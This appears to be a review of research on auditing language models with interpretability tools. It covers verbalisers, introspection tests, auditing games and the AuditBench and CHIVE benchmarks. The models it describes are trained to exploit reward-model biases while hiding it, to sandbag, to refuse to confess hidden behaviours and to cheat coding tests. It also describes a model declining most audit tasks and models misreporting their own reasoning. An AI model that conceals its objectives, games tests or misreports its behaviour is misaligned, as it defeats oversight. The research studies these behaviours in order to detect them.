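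The target model read a short text, and the verbaliser answered one of six kinds of factual question about it, such as which sport an athlete plays or which currency a country uses. The input-only baseline was the same language model, given the question and the text.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

LIT beat the text-only baseline on some kinds of question. With Llama, for instance, it identified athletes' sports 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the baseline. But on average it did no better, so a good score on these tests isn't evidence that a verbaliser has extracted any information beyond what is in the text.

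Li and colleagues tested whether a verbaliser could recover the text from the activations alone. They trained another model to reconstruct a passage from the activations the passage had produced, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model and asked the same questions. With activations from every token, this method averaged 64%, the same as LIT. It did less well with a single activation, which preserves less of the text. The experiment shows that reconstructing the text could account for most of LIT's success, but not that LIT actually works that way.

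The researchers then tested the verbalisers on facts that only the target models had been trained on, taken from biographies of invented people. In one version, the names fitted the facts, so someone with a typically Japanese name might come from Japan. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the facts so that the names no longer indicated the country, and accuracy fell to 3%. The verbaliser's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, which suggests that it based its answers on the names.

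A third version used made-up names and attributes. LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes, even though the target model had learned them.

Li and colleagues also reversed the test, giving the verbaliser knowledge that the target lacked. LIT still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. The target's activations couldn't have contained these facts, so the verbaliser must have supplied them, though some of the answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

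The zeros are weaker evidence against the verbalisers than they look. In a larger version of the made-up world, a linear probe on the target's activations identified the attributes only 18% to 38% of the time. The verbalisers may have failed partly because the activations contained little that any method could easily read.

Newer verbalisers have passed one test that text inversion can't explain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Three versions of a model, each with a different secret, received the same text, and the same autoencoder produced a different answer for each. Since the text was identical, the differences must have come from the activations.

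That rules out text inversion but not the elicitation confounder, because skilful questioning might also have revealed the secret word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests similar models with both black-box prompting and activations. It finds that an activation oracle can recover a secret even when the model keeps it out of its text. It also warns that an oracle can learn to ignore or suppress a concept, so the information may be present even if a verbaliser doesn't report it.

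More training doesn't always improve these tools either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether natural language autoencoders could reveal hidden knowledge, show whether a hint had misled a model, and expose a fabrication that the model had not admitted. Scores on every test improved early in training, but extended training made some of them worse.

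### Does a model know itself better than another model can?

Some researchers train a model to answer questions about itself instead of using a separate tool to read its internals. A model with access to its own internals might detect things that no outside observer could. But a model can also get better at predicting its own behaviour just by learning from past examples of it, and an outside observer would learn equally well from the same examples.

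The standard test separates these possibilities by training two models on the same data about a target. One is the target itself (self-trained), and the other is a different model (cross-trained). Researchers then compare their predictions on new cases:

own-model advantage = self-trained score − cross-trained score

One model might simply be a better learner, so a careful experiment makes each of them the target in turn.

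*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early positive result from Binder and colleagues, who found that a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. It also describes a negative result from Song and colleagues, who compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

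*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) reported that, on three tasks, models explained their own computations better than other models explained them. A different team tested verbalisers.

One task was to describe what activates a feature inside Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scored the descriptions by comparing them with reference descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, and Qwen3-8B, trained on the same data, scored 70.3. The gap was much wider for descriptions of whole activations, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7 and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1 on how well their descriptions predicted the activations.

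However, Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 77.0 and 49.3, about as well as the target itself. A much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 12.6 on whole activations, rising to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a mapping between the two models' activations. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from compatible activations, which closely related models can share. This makes related models a good starting point for building verbalisers, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge in any stronger sense.

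For another task, the researchers replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations with activations from a different prompt, then asked the self-trained model and the cross-trained Llama model what Qwen3-8B would now answer. The self-trained model was exactly right 64.0% of the time and the Llama model 54.1%.

The gap was wider on a task that involved only text. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the trained models had to predict how its answer would change without the hint. The self-trained model was exactly right 83.4% of the time and the cross-trained model 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 8.9% of the time.

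A self-trained model can do this by working out how it would answer the question without the hint, whereas a different model would often choose another answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a similar point about Binder and colleagues' result, which is consistent with a model simulating its own computation. The self-trained model's advantage over another model is real, but an auditor could get the same information by deleting the hint and asking the question again.

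### Why later results differ

Karvonen and colleagues ran the test on a wider range of behaviour and found that models had no advantage in judging claims about themselves. They used nearly the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and trained one copy of each on 23,944 claims about itself and another copy on the same number about the other model. Each claim stated that a particular edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims about each model, the other model's trained copy did as well as the model's own. All four trained copies matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts but had not been trained on the claims.

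They suggest two explanations. The first is that own-model advantages may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none when they used hints. The second is that both models may first need to learn what the target usually does, which takes more data when its behaviour is more varied, before the self-trained model can benefit from its own internals. The second explanation fits poorly with Li, Guo and colleagues' result on feature descriptions, where the own-model advantage was largest when training data was scarce, though the tasks are very different.

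Training might also have changed the model so much that it was no longer predicting itself. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by adding a penalty that kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions did not improve.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a broader set of tasks. In one, they added a misleading fact to a maths problem and asked models whether it would change their answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered no, but the fact changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten. Training improved self-prediction in three families of open models, but comparisons across families showed no consistent sign that the improvement came from access to internals.

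They scored models against a rule that uses only how often each outcome occurs, so a model earned no credit for always predicting the more common outcome.

Knowing how other models behave gives a stronger prior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that the average behaviour of other models predicted what a model would do much better than the model's own account did. On one measure, averaged over the tests, other models' behaviour scored 0.60 and self-reports scored 0.08. Showing a model its own history raised the self-report score to 0.27. Much of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore be knowledge of how language models usually behave, and the paper proposes scoring models on how they differ from the average.

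The newest positive result comes from larger models. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role called the "observer". The observer's average AUROC was 0.907 on tests for problems such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

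That gap is more than 0.2, but the cross-trained models are a weak baseline. A capable outside model that read only the transcripts, without this training, scored 0.828. The cross-trained models scored lower, so their training may have transferred badly. The observer led the outside model by 0.079. When the methods reasoned before answering, the observer scored 0.823 and roughly matched the outside model.

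The observer may still be a useful tool, but it is unclear how much of its lead comes from access to its own internals. A better test would use a cross-trained model that does at least as well as an untrained reader of the transcript.

### Can models notice changes to their own activations?

Other studies have looked for introspection by asking models directly about their activations. In one design, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, then show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new ones. The model might succeed without access to its activations, because the groups may also differ in something visible in the text, such as whether a sentence describes unethical behaviour.

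Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the initial word vectors, before the model had processed them in context. The classifiers did as well as the models or better. In a related control, they defined the groups using randomly assigned labels, which removed the connection with meaning, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

They found the same shortcut in a test of whether models know how strongly they hold a belief. A model might know that Paris is the capital of France but read a text saying the capital is Rome. The task was to predict which of three groups the model's internal conflict fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% and 54% of the time on two versions of the task. A classifier that saw only two words, "France" and "Rome" in this example, was right 50% and 55% of the time.

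Another experiment tested whether a model could detect tampering with its activations. Researchers at Anthropic added an activation pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and asked Claude whether it noticed anything unusual. It sometimes did, and could sometimes name the concept. Nothing in the text revealed the answer, so this experiment avoids the problem of visible clues.

But a model that detects an anomaly can't necessarily identify the cause as internal. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both detected real tampering, often reported tampering here too. They still couldn't distinguish altered activations from an altered prompt when the choices included "the prompt was manipulated". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*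 (2026) makes a related criticism, that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept behind it.

The researchers could not test the version of Claude used in the original study, which may have been better at this. Still, the result limits how useful such reports are to an auditor, who would need to know whether an alarm came from something hidden or from an odd sentence visible in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but not "universal" or "reliable".

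### Small models and planted rules

Most of this evidence comes from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones auditors most need to understand. Larger models might represent more information that doesn't appear in their answers, which would give white-box tools more to find, but they might also be better at explaining themselves, which would strengthen the black-box baseline. Li and colleagues leave open whether verbalisers become more faithful with size.

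Pando's rules are also much simpler than most real behaviour. They are short checklists over labelled fields, which suits methods that score each field. Zhong and colleagues argue that this simplicity makes the tools' failures more worrying, because a tool that can't recover a three-field rule from a small model is unlikely to do better on a real audit.

The argument is weaker for SAEs. Pando's SAEs were trained on the original Gemma model, which had no hidden rule, so they may have had no feature for the rule. Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by mixing ordinary text into the target models' training. In a smaller test on car models, SAE features still stayed within two points of the no-tool baseline.

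Planted behaviour can also make a tool look better than it is. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves conspicuous traces in a model's activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. An auditor can find these by looking for anything out of place. The cause of natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part mattered.

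Pando's rules resemble natural behaviour in that every relevant field is visible. Gradient methods were the only white-box tools that helped on Pando. Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift on natural behaviour from activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs, but they did not test gradient methods.

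## Do interpretability tools help auditors find planted behaviours?

Pando's agents had to work from ten decisions picked at random, but a real auditor can ask a model anything and follow up on odd answers. Researchers use auditing games to test tools under these freer conditions. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour. A second team, which doesn't know the behaviour, investigates the model and writes a report. The first team can grade the report because it knows the answer.

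The best-known game uses the version of Claude that puts chocolate into every recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how its makers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. The makers then taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor must work out that the model's odd habits all exploit these supposed biases. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams that played this game found the hidden objective.

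Auditing games with human players are a poor way to measure how much a tool helps. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and a study would need far more of them than anyone can recruit. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic used AI agents as the auditors instead. An agent starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can run it many times both with and without a tool.

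A single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won the auditing game 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The extra 29 points came from more attempts rather than a new interpretability method. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so both figures may be too high. Agents also lose track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person.

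### Searching the training data

SAEs at first looked very good at finding planted behaviours. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how auditors gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One was for reward-model bias. Auditors interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most, and doing so for this feature led them directly to the invented documents.

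The researchers thought they had extracted knowledge the model was concealing. They then used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks training documents by how close they are in meaning to the query. The search found the incriminating documents equally well without examining the model. Matching topics was enough because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems doing things that nobody intended. Access to the training data may also have determined which human teams succeeded, since the only team without it was the one that failed.

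Anthropic also found a query for which only the SAE worked. If an auditor tries to find out why the model put chocolate in an omelette by searching the data with the recipe's text, the search returns only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe represent reward-model bias, and by switching these on and off, the researchers confirmed that they caused the chocolate to appear. With the SAE, the auditor could find the cause without guessing the topic. However, an auditor who suspected the training process could have searched for "reward model" instead, as agents in a later audit often did.

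The SAE may also have worked partly as a search engine. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but not with one whose training data left out the invented documents. To test whether a tool can recover the hidden motivation from the model, researchers have to withhold those documents from the auditor and exclude them from the tool's training data.

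### The natural language autoencoder audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with natural language autoencoders. They trained an autoencoder and an SAE on generic text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. They varied which tools the auditor had and how much of the target's training data it could search.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the autoencoder | Effect of adding the SAE |
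|---|---|---|
| None | Success rises from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable gain |
| Everything | Success rises | No reliable gain |
| Only the pretraining text, which includes the invented documents | No gain | No reliable gain |

The success rates without training data are those that Anthropic gives in its companion article.

Agents did better with only the pretraining text than with all the data, because when they could search everything, they assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and looked mainly there. When they had only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, so the autoencoder was nearly a distraction. With full data, the autoencoder's uplift is therefore measured against agents who were searching in the wrong place. Telling them to start with the pretraining text might have helped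 as much as the autoencoder did.

The uplift without training data is better evidence, because the agents had nothing to search. That uplift still depends on how the researchers graded the reports. A report counted as a success if it showed that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. The grading rubric came from the earlier study of agents and gave too little credit to reports that established this from the model's internals, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause to credit such evidence. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the AI grader matched their judgements. They then froze the rubric and applied it to every run.

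The clause is reasonable, since an agent without training data would otherwise have had great difficulty winning. But an agent that reached the right conclusion just by talking to the model might have had nothing that the rubric accepted as proof, while an agent with the autoencoder could quote the autoencoder's text. Some of the uplift may therefore reflect what evidence the agents could present rather than what they had worked out. This difference in evidence can't explain all of the uplift, because agents with SAEs could have used the same clause and still hardly ever won.

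The comparison with the SAE is also not quite even. The autoencoder began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the invented documents. The SAE was trained only on generic text and never developed a feature for reward-model bias. A company auditing its own model could also start from a copy, so this is no objection to using the tool. But it is unclear whether the autoencoder decoded the motivation from the activations or partly supplied it from its own weights. A sham control could help settle this, for example by giving the same autoencoder activations from a model without the hidden motivation.

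Agents that used the autoencoder were better at connecting a habit to its cause, but they did not find significantly more of the habits.

### The advantage of hindsight

Both tools read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced references to some of the individual biases but none to reward models. The researchers who picked the layer knew the answer, although the agent didn't. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have to guess the layer or train autoencoders on several layers.

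In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators had to pick out which of five models were sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming on tests. They classified one model correctly, and two once they could also train the models. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers tried SAEs and other methods that the investigators had not used, and several showed promise. Taylor and colleagues don't treat this hindsight result as strong evidence that the investigators could have won, because people in a timed audit can try only a few methods and settings and can't check which ones give the right answer.

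### AuditBench

A tool can also do well in a game with one target because it happens to suit that target. AuditBench has 56 target models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, implanted each in two ways, and used two ways of training the resulting models not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, some models favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

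Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 transcripts that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that after this training, the transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained models on 51%. If a model confesses readily, an audit would mostly test whether the auditor thought to ask it about the behaviour.

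To make the models more secretive, the researchers collected prompts that drew out confessions and had another AI rewrite the answers to remove the confessions. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the rest with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. KTO cut the confession rate to about 1% for transcript-trained models and 2% for document-trained ones.

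The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and had at most one other tool. With 13 configurations and 16 attempts at each model, the study comprises more than 11,000 audits. Success rates across all 56 models ranged widely:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
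| Prefilled answers, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box and rely on an auxiliary AI to write their prompts. User persona sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own, which can reveal things it learned to hide only when speaking as the assistant. Honesty steering, a white-box tool that shifts the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers, did far worse than no tool.

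The other white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and a second kind of steering, which uses the difference between activations on prompts that draw out confessions and activations on ordinary prompts. How useful these tools were depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| Target models | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
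| Transcripts, then SFT | Almost none |
| Documents, then KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts, then KTO | 3.8 points worse |

The average understates how useful some of these tools were on the easiest group, because honesty steering scored 11 points below ordinary chat there. The other four tools must have averaged about 51%, roughly 11 points above chat. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering were the strongest, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group. But text completion with generated prompts, a black-box method, reached 86.6% on the same models, so a laboratory would have done better using it even where white-box tools worked.

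The 86.6% arises because text completion makes the model continue raw text, which is how the document-trained models learned their behaviour, so they tend to write more of the same. On the transcript-trained models, text completion's gains were modest after SFT and mostly gone after KTO. In the group that combined transcripts with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat, and the best beat it by 2.1 points, or about five of the 224 attempts. The overall score of 58.0% depends on document-trained models making up half the benchmark, and nobody knows whether a dangerous future model would resemble that half or the transcript-trained half.

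The tuning may have made the SFT groups look easier to audit than they are. The team developed its tools on 12 models, all from those groups, and included those models in the final results. It did not tune any of the tools for KTO models.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests a later white-box method, which compares a trained model's weights with the original's and keeps only the strongest direction of change. It improved substantially on earlier methods for document-trained models, but results on transcript-trained models again stayed near the baseline. A black-box method in the same study, which exaggerates the differences between the two models' word probabilities, did as well as the white-box one.

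### When an SAE made the difference

One AuditBench model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. On the document-trained SFT version, the investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. The SAE listed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until it noticed that the model was biased against regulation only in that area.

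The SAE gave a large uplift over chat, but activation oracles found the same behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts, and prefilling and text completion with generated prompts each found it in 15. The SAE's information was useful, but auditors could get it more reliably and with fewer resources without looking inside the model.

No white-box tool helped with the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. User persona sampling with generated prompts raised success to 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. When the target had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the target treated people from different laboratories.

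### Why good evidence didn't lead to better verdicts

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They applied each tool to the target models and asked a language model whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often gave the investigator little help. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they identified three causes from the investigator's transcripts.

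When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator a plain text-completion tool, it didn't use the tool in two thirds of attempts. With this plain version, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours in document-trained models that the version with generated prompts reliably exposed. It also wasted prefilled answers on words that the target would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted investigators. Those who read summaries of Petri's transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that other investigators almost never raised. They identified the models that defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for chat alone, but their success on the animal welfare models, which refuse to give information that could be used to harm animals,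 dropped from 60 of 64 to 37. With honesty steering, models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and investigators followed up these false leads.

In other cases the investigator saw the evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Investigators also misread black-box evidence. Another model grows more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and Petri's summaries described exactly this, but investigators took it for flattery.

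Part of the gap may come from using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator, since it is a small model by current standards. A more capable model might use the tools better, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. But it would probably also do better with chat alone, so a narrower gap would not necessarily mean that the tools add more.

### How the behaviour got there

AuditBench's four groups differ in more than their training methods, because the researchers did not match how strongly the models show their behaviours. A behaviour that appears more often should be easier to find with any tool. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of this difference. They trained 61 small models, of about one billion parameters each, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes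 up, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it at about the same rate, mostly within six percentage points of a reference version.

Most versions learned the quirk after normal training, from transcripts, documents or pairs of better and worse answers. The most realistic method instead worked the quirk into the preference data from one stage of normal training. The researchers then trained another 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from the answers of a teacher that already has the quirk.

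Even when the quirk was equally strong, tools found it much more easily in some models than in others. Activation oracles read activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and a language model tried to guess the quirk from their output. It was right 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the distilled ones. For students whose teachers had learned from pairs of answers, accuracy fell to 5.6%. For every quirk, the versions that had it worked into their normal training were also among the hardest to detect the quirk in with activation oracles and steering.

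Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data usually used to plant a quirk has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in the model's activations. A student model learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't pick up that style. If that is right, white-box tools succeed on planted behaviours partly because they detect traces of the training data's style, not just the behaviour itself.

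Beyond this, the results were erratic. The ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to the next. Adding an equal amount of unrelated training data, which should make a quirk harder to find, substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Chance in the training doesn't seem to be the reason, because the scores barely changed when the researchers shuffled the order of the training data and retrained the cake models. A tool's score on one set of planted behaviours is therefore a weak guide to its score on another, let alone on behaviour that nobody planted, where Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift.

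The study also had a no-tool baseline, in which a language model read samples of each model's answers without any interpretability tool. For most models, it learned almost nothing about the quirk. The researchers left out the document-trained submarine models because their answers revealed too much about the quirk. Nearly all of the oracles' accuracy therefore counts as uplift over this baseline, but the baseline is weak because the prompts had nothing to do with the quirk. An auditor who asked a few of these models for dinner suggestions would soon have noticed that they suggested Italian food. The study was designed to measure how much a tool's score depends on the target, and it provides good evidence of that, but its results are poor evidence that oracles work better than questioning the models.

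The best results also generally required a copy of the model from before it had the quirk, so the tools could work on the difference between the two sets of activations. An auditor of a real model may not have such a copy. In a follow-up, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that an activation oracle trained on a model that already has an unwanted behaviour becomes unreliable at detecting the same behaviour in other models.

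### Auditing with and without the weights

None of these studies gave the same auditor two versions of the same tool, one with access to the target's internals and one without. Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang did this in *Computation, not weight access* (2026) with much simpler targets, networks that predict whether a patient will die. They planted relationships in networks trained on simulated patients, such as a risk of death that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. They then gave GPT-6 Astra a tool for running calculations, which held either the network's weights or only a function that returned its predictions.

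Access to the weights made no noticeable difference. With the calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. In the largest networks, with 38,401 weights, its estimates of the relationship's strength were between 0.98 and 1.08 times the true value when it had the weights and between 0.97 and 1.04 times when it did not.

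The instructions and the ability to calculate mattered far more. When the model had the weights in its prompt but could not run calculations, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. With a one-sentence instruction, it also declined 17 of 21 tasks to audit or repair a network, saying they had no unique answer. When another paragraph told it to make reasonable choices and state them, it declined none of 24. If researchers had given that paragraph only to the auditor with the weights, they would have measured a large uplift that the weights did not cause.

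In a second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used models trained on data from real stroke patients. They planted a flaw in each of 24 models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor, and mixed them with eight clean ones. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times using only queries, without knowing which had flaws, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of the 24 models. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24, but they knew which kinds of flaw it should look for.

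Only the two clean neural networks were audited with the weights available, so the study can't show whether weights help auditors find flaws. The weights hardly improved GPT-6 Astra's description of what these two networks compute. The description accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them.

These targets are well suited to auditing by query. The stroke models have only 25 inputs and return an exact number each time, so a short program can test thousands of hypothetical patients. A language model has too many possible inputs to cover this way, so an auditor may never see a behaviour that has a rare trigger. White-box tools should be most likely to help with such behaviours, but on AuditBench only a black-box tool found the one that depended on meeting an Anthropic researcher.

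Tests on the clean models also revealed false alarms, which most auditing games do not count. Liu and Yang asked the auditor for every problem it could find, and it listed an average of 17.3 on clean models and 10.0 on flawed ones. Most of the reports that failed a check against the model described real effects that were small or limited to some patients, but 15% of all the reports they could check described something that was not there. On AuditBench, every target has a hidden behaviour and the investigator gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, so a tool that made it suspicious of harmless models would not lower its score.

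## Do interpretability tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted?

When a model does something odd that nobody planted, investigators have no known answer to grade an explanation against. They can still test the predictions of any plausible explanations they have.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. Anyone who believes the explanation will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation doesn't describe how the model decides. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use this example to define counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. They found that language models' explanations often led to wrong predictions, and that plausible-sounding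 explanations were no more reliable than others.

The no-tool baseline here is a prediction made without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor make this guess first, then guess again with the explanation.

### Finding odd behaviour and its causes

Most earlier tests of this kind relied on hints planted in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues wanted behaviour with more varied causes, so they built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

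1. A target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt to test possible causes and collects 30 new answers after each edit.
4. A judge checks how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

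In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in about 57%. Gemma seems to have inferred the range from the parameter names rather than the arithmetic.

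The researchers turned experiments like these into claims that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the claims in between. Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Showing Gemma the function without the rest of the script changed it by about 6 points, so a claim about that edit would be false. The gap between the thresholds matters because two batches of 30 answers can easily differ by 13 points by chance.

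False claims are hard to dismiss because each describes an edit that the investigator thought worth testing. The researchers also removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the effect didn't reproduce. That left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma.

### Three tools against a careful reader

Claude Opus 4.8 then read each claim with its transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other predictors. The table shows the AUROC for each.

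| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score over the transcript alone. Gemini's score fell sharply, by 0.139, when the autoencoder's output was added, although it could have ignored the extra text and kept its original score.

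Neither larger budgets nor better prompts produced a gain. Across budgets, Opus's score with a tool differed from the baseline by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. Giving the predictor the autoencoder's description of every token in short transcripts didn't help either, so the problem wasn't only that it was choosing the wrong tokens to inspect. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for the full set of 4,433 unfiltered claims.

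A ceiling effect is also unlikely. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the transcript-only score rose to 0.87. The researchers then kept only the claims on which the transcript-only predictor had been unsure, which lowered its score to 0.78. This selection should favour the tools, but they still gave no uplift.

The transcript did not reveal every cause of a model's behaviour. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

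### Why the tools didn't help

Opus took the tools into account, changing its yes-or-no verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool and whether the claim was true. Two examples from earlier runs show how the same kind of evidence could help or hurt.

In one case, a user wanted a small model for building a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stated that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, and Opus lowered its estimate that the claim was true from 50% to 25%. The change was in the right direction, since Gemma kept recommending the same kind of model.

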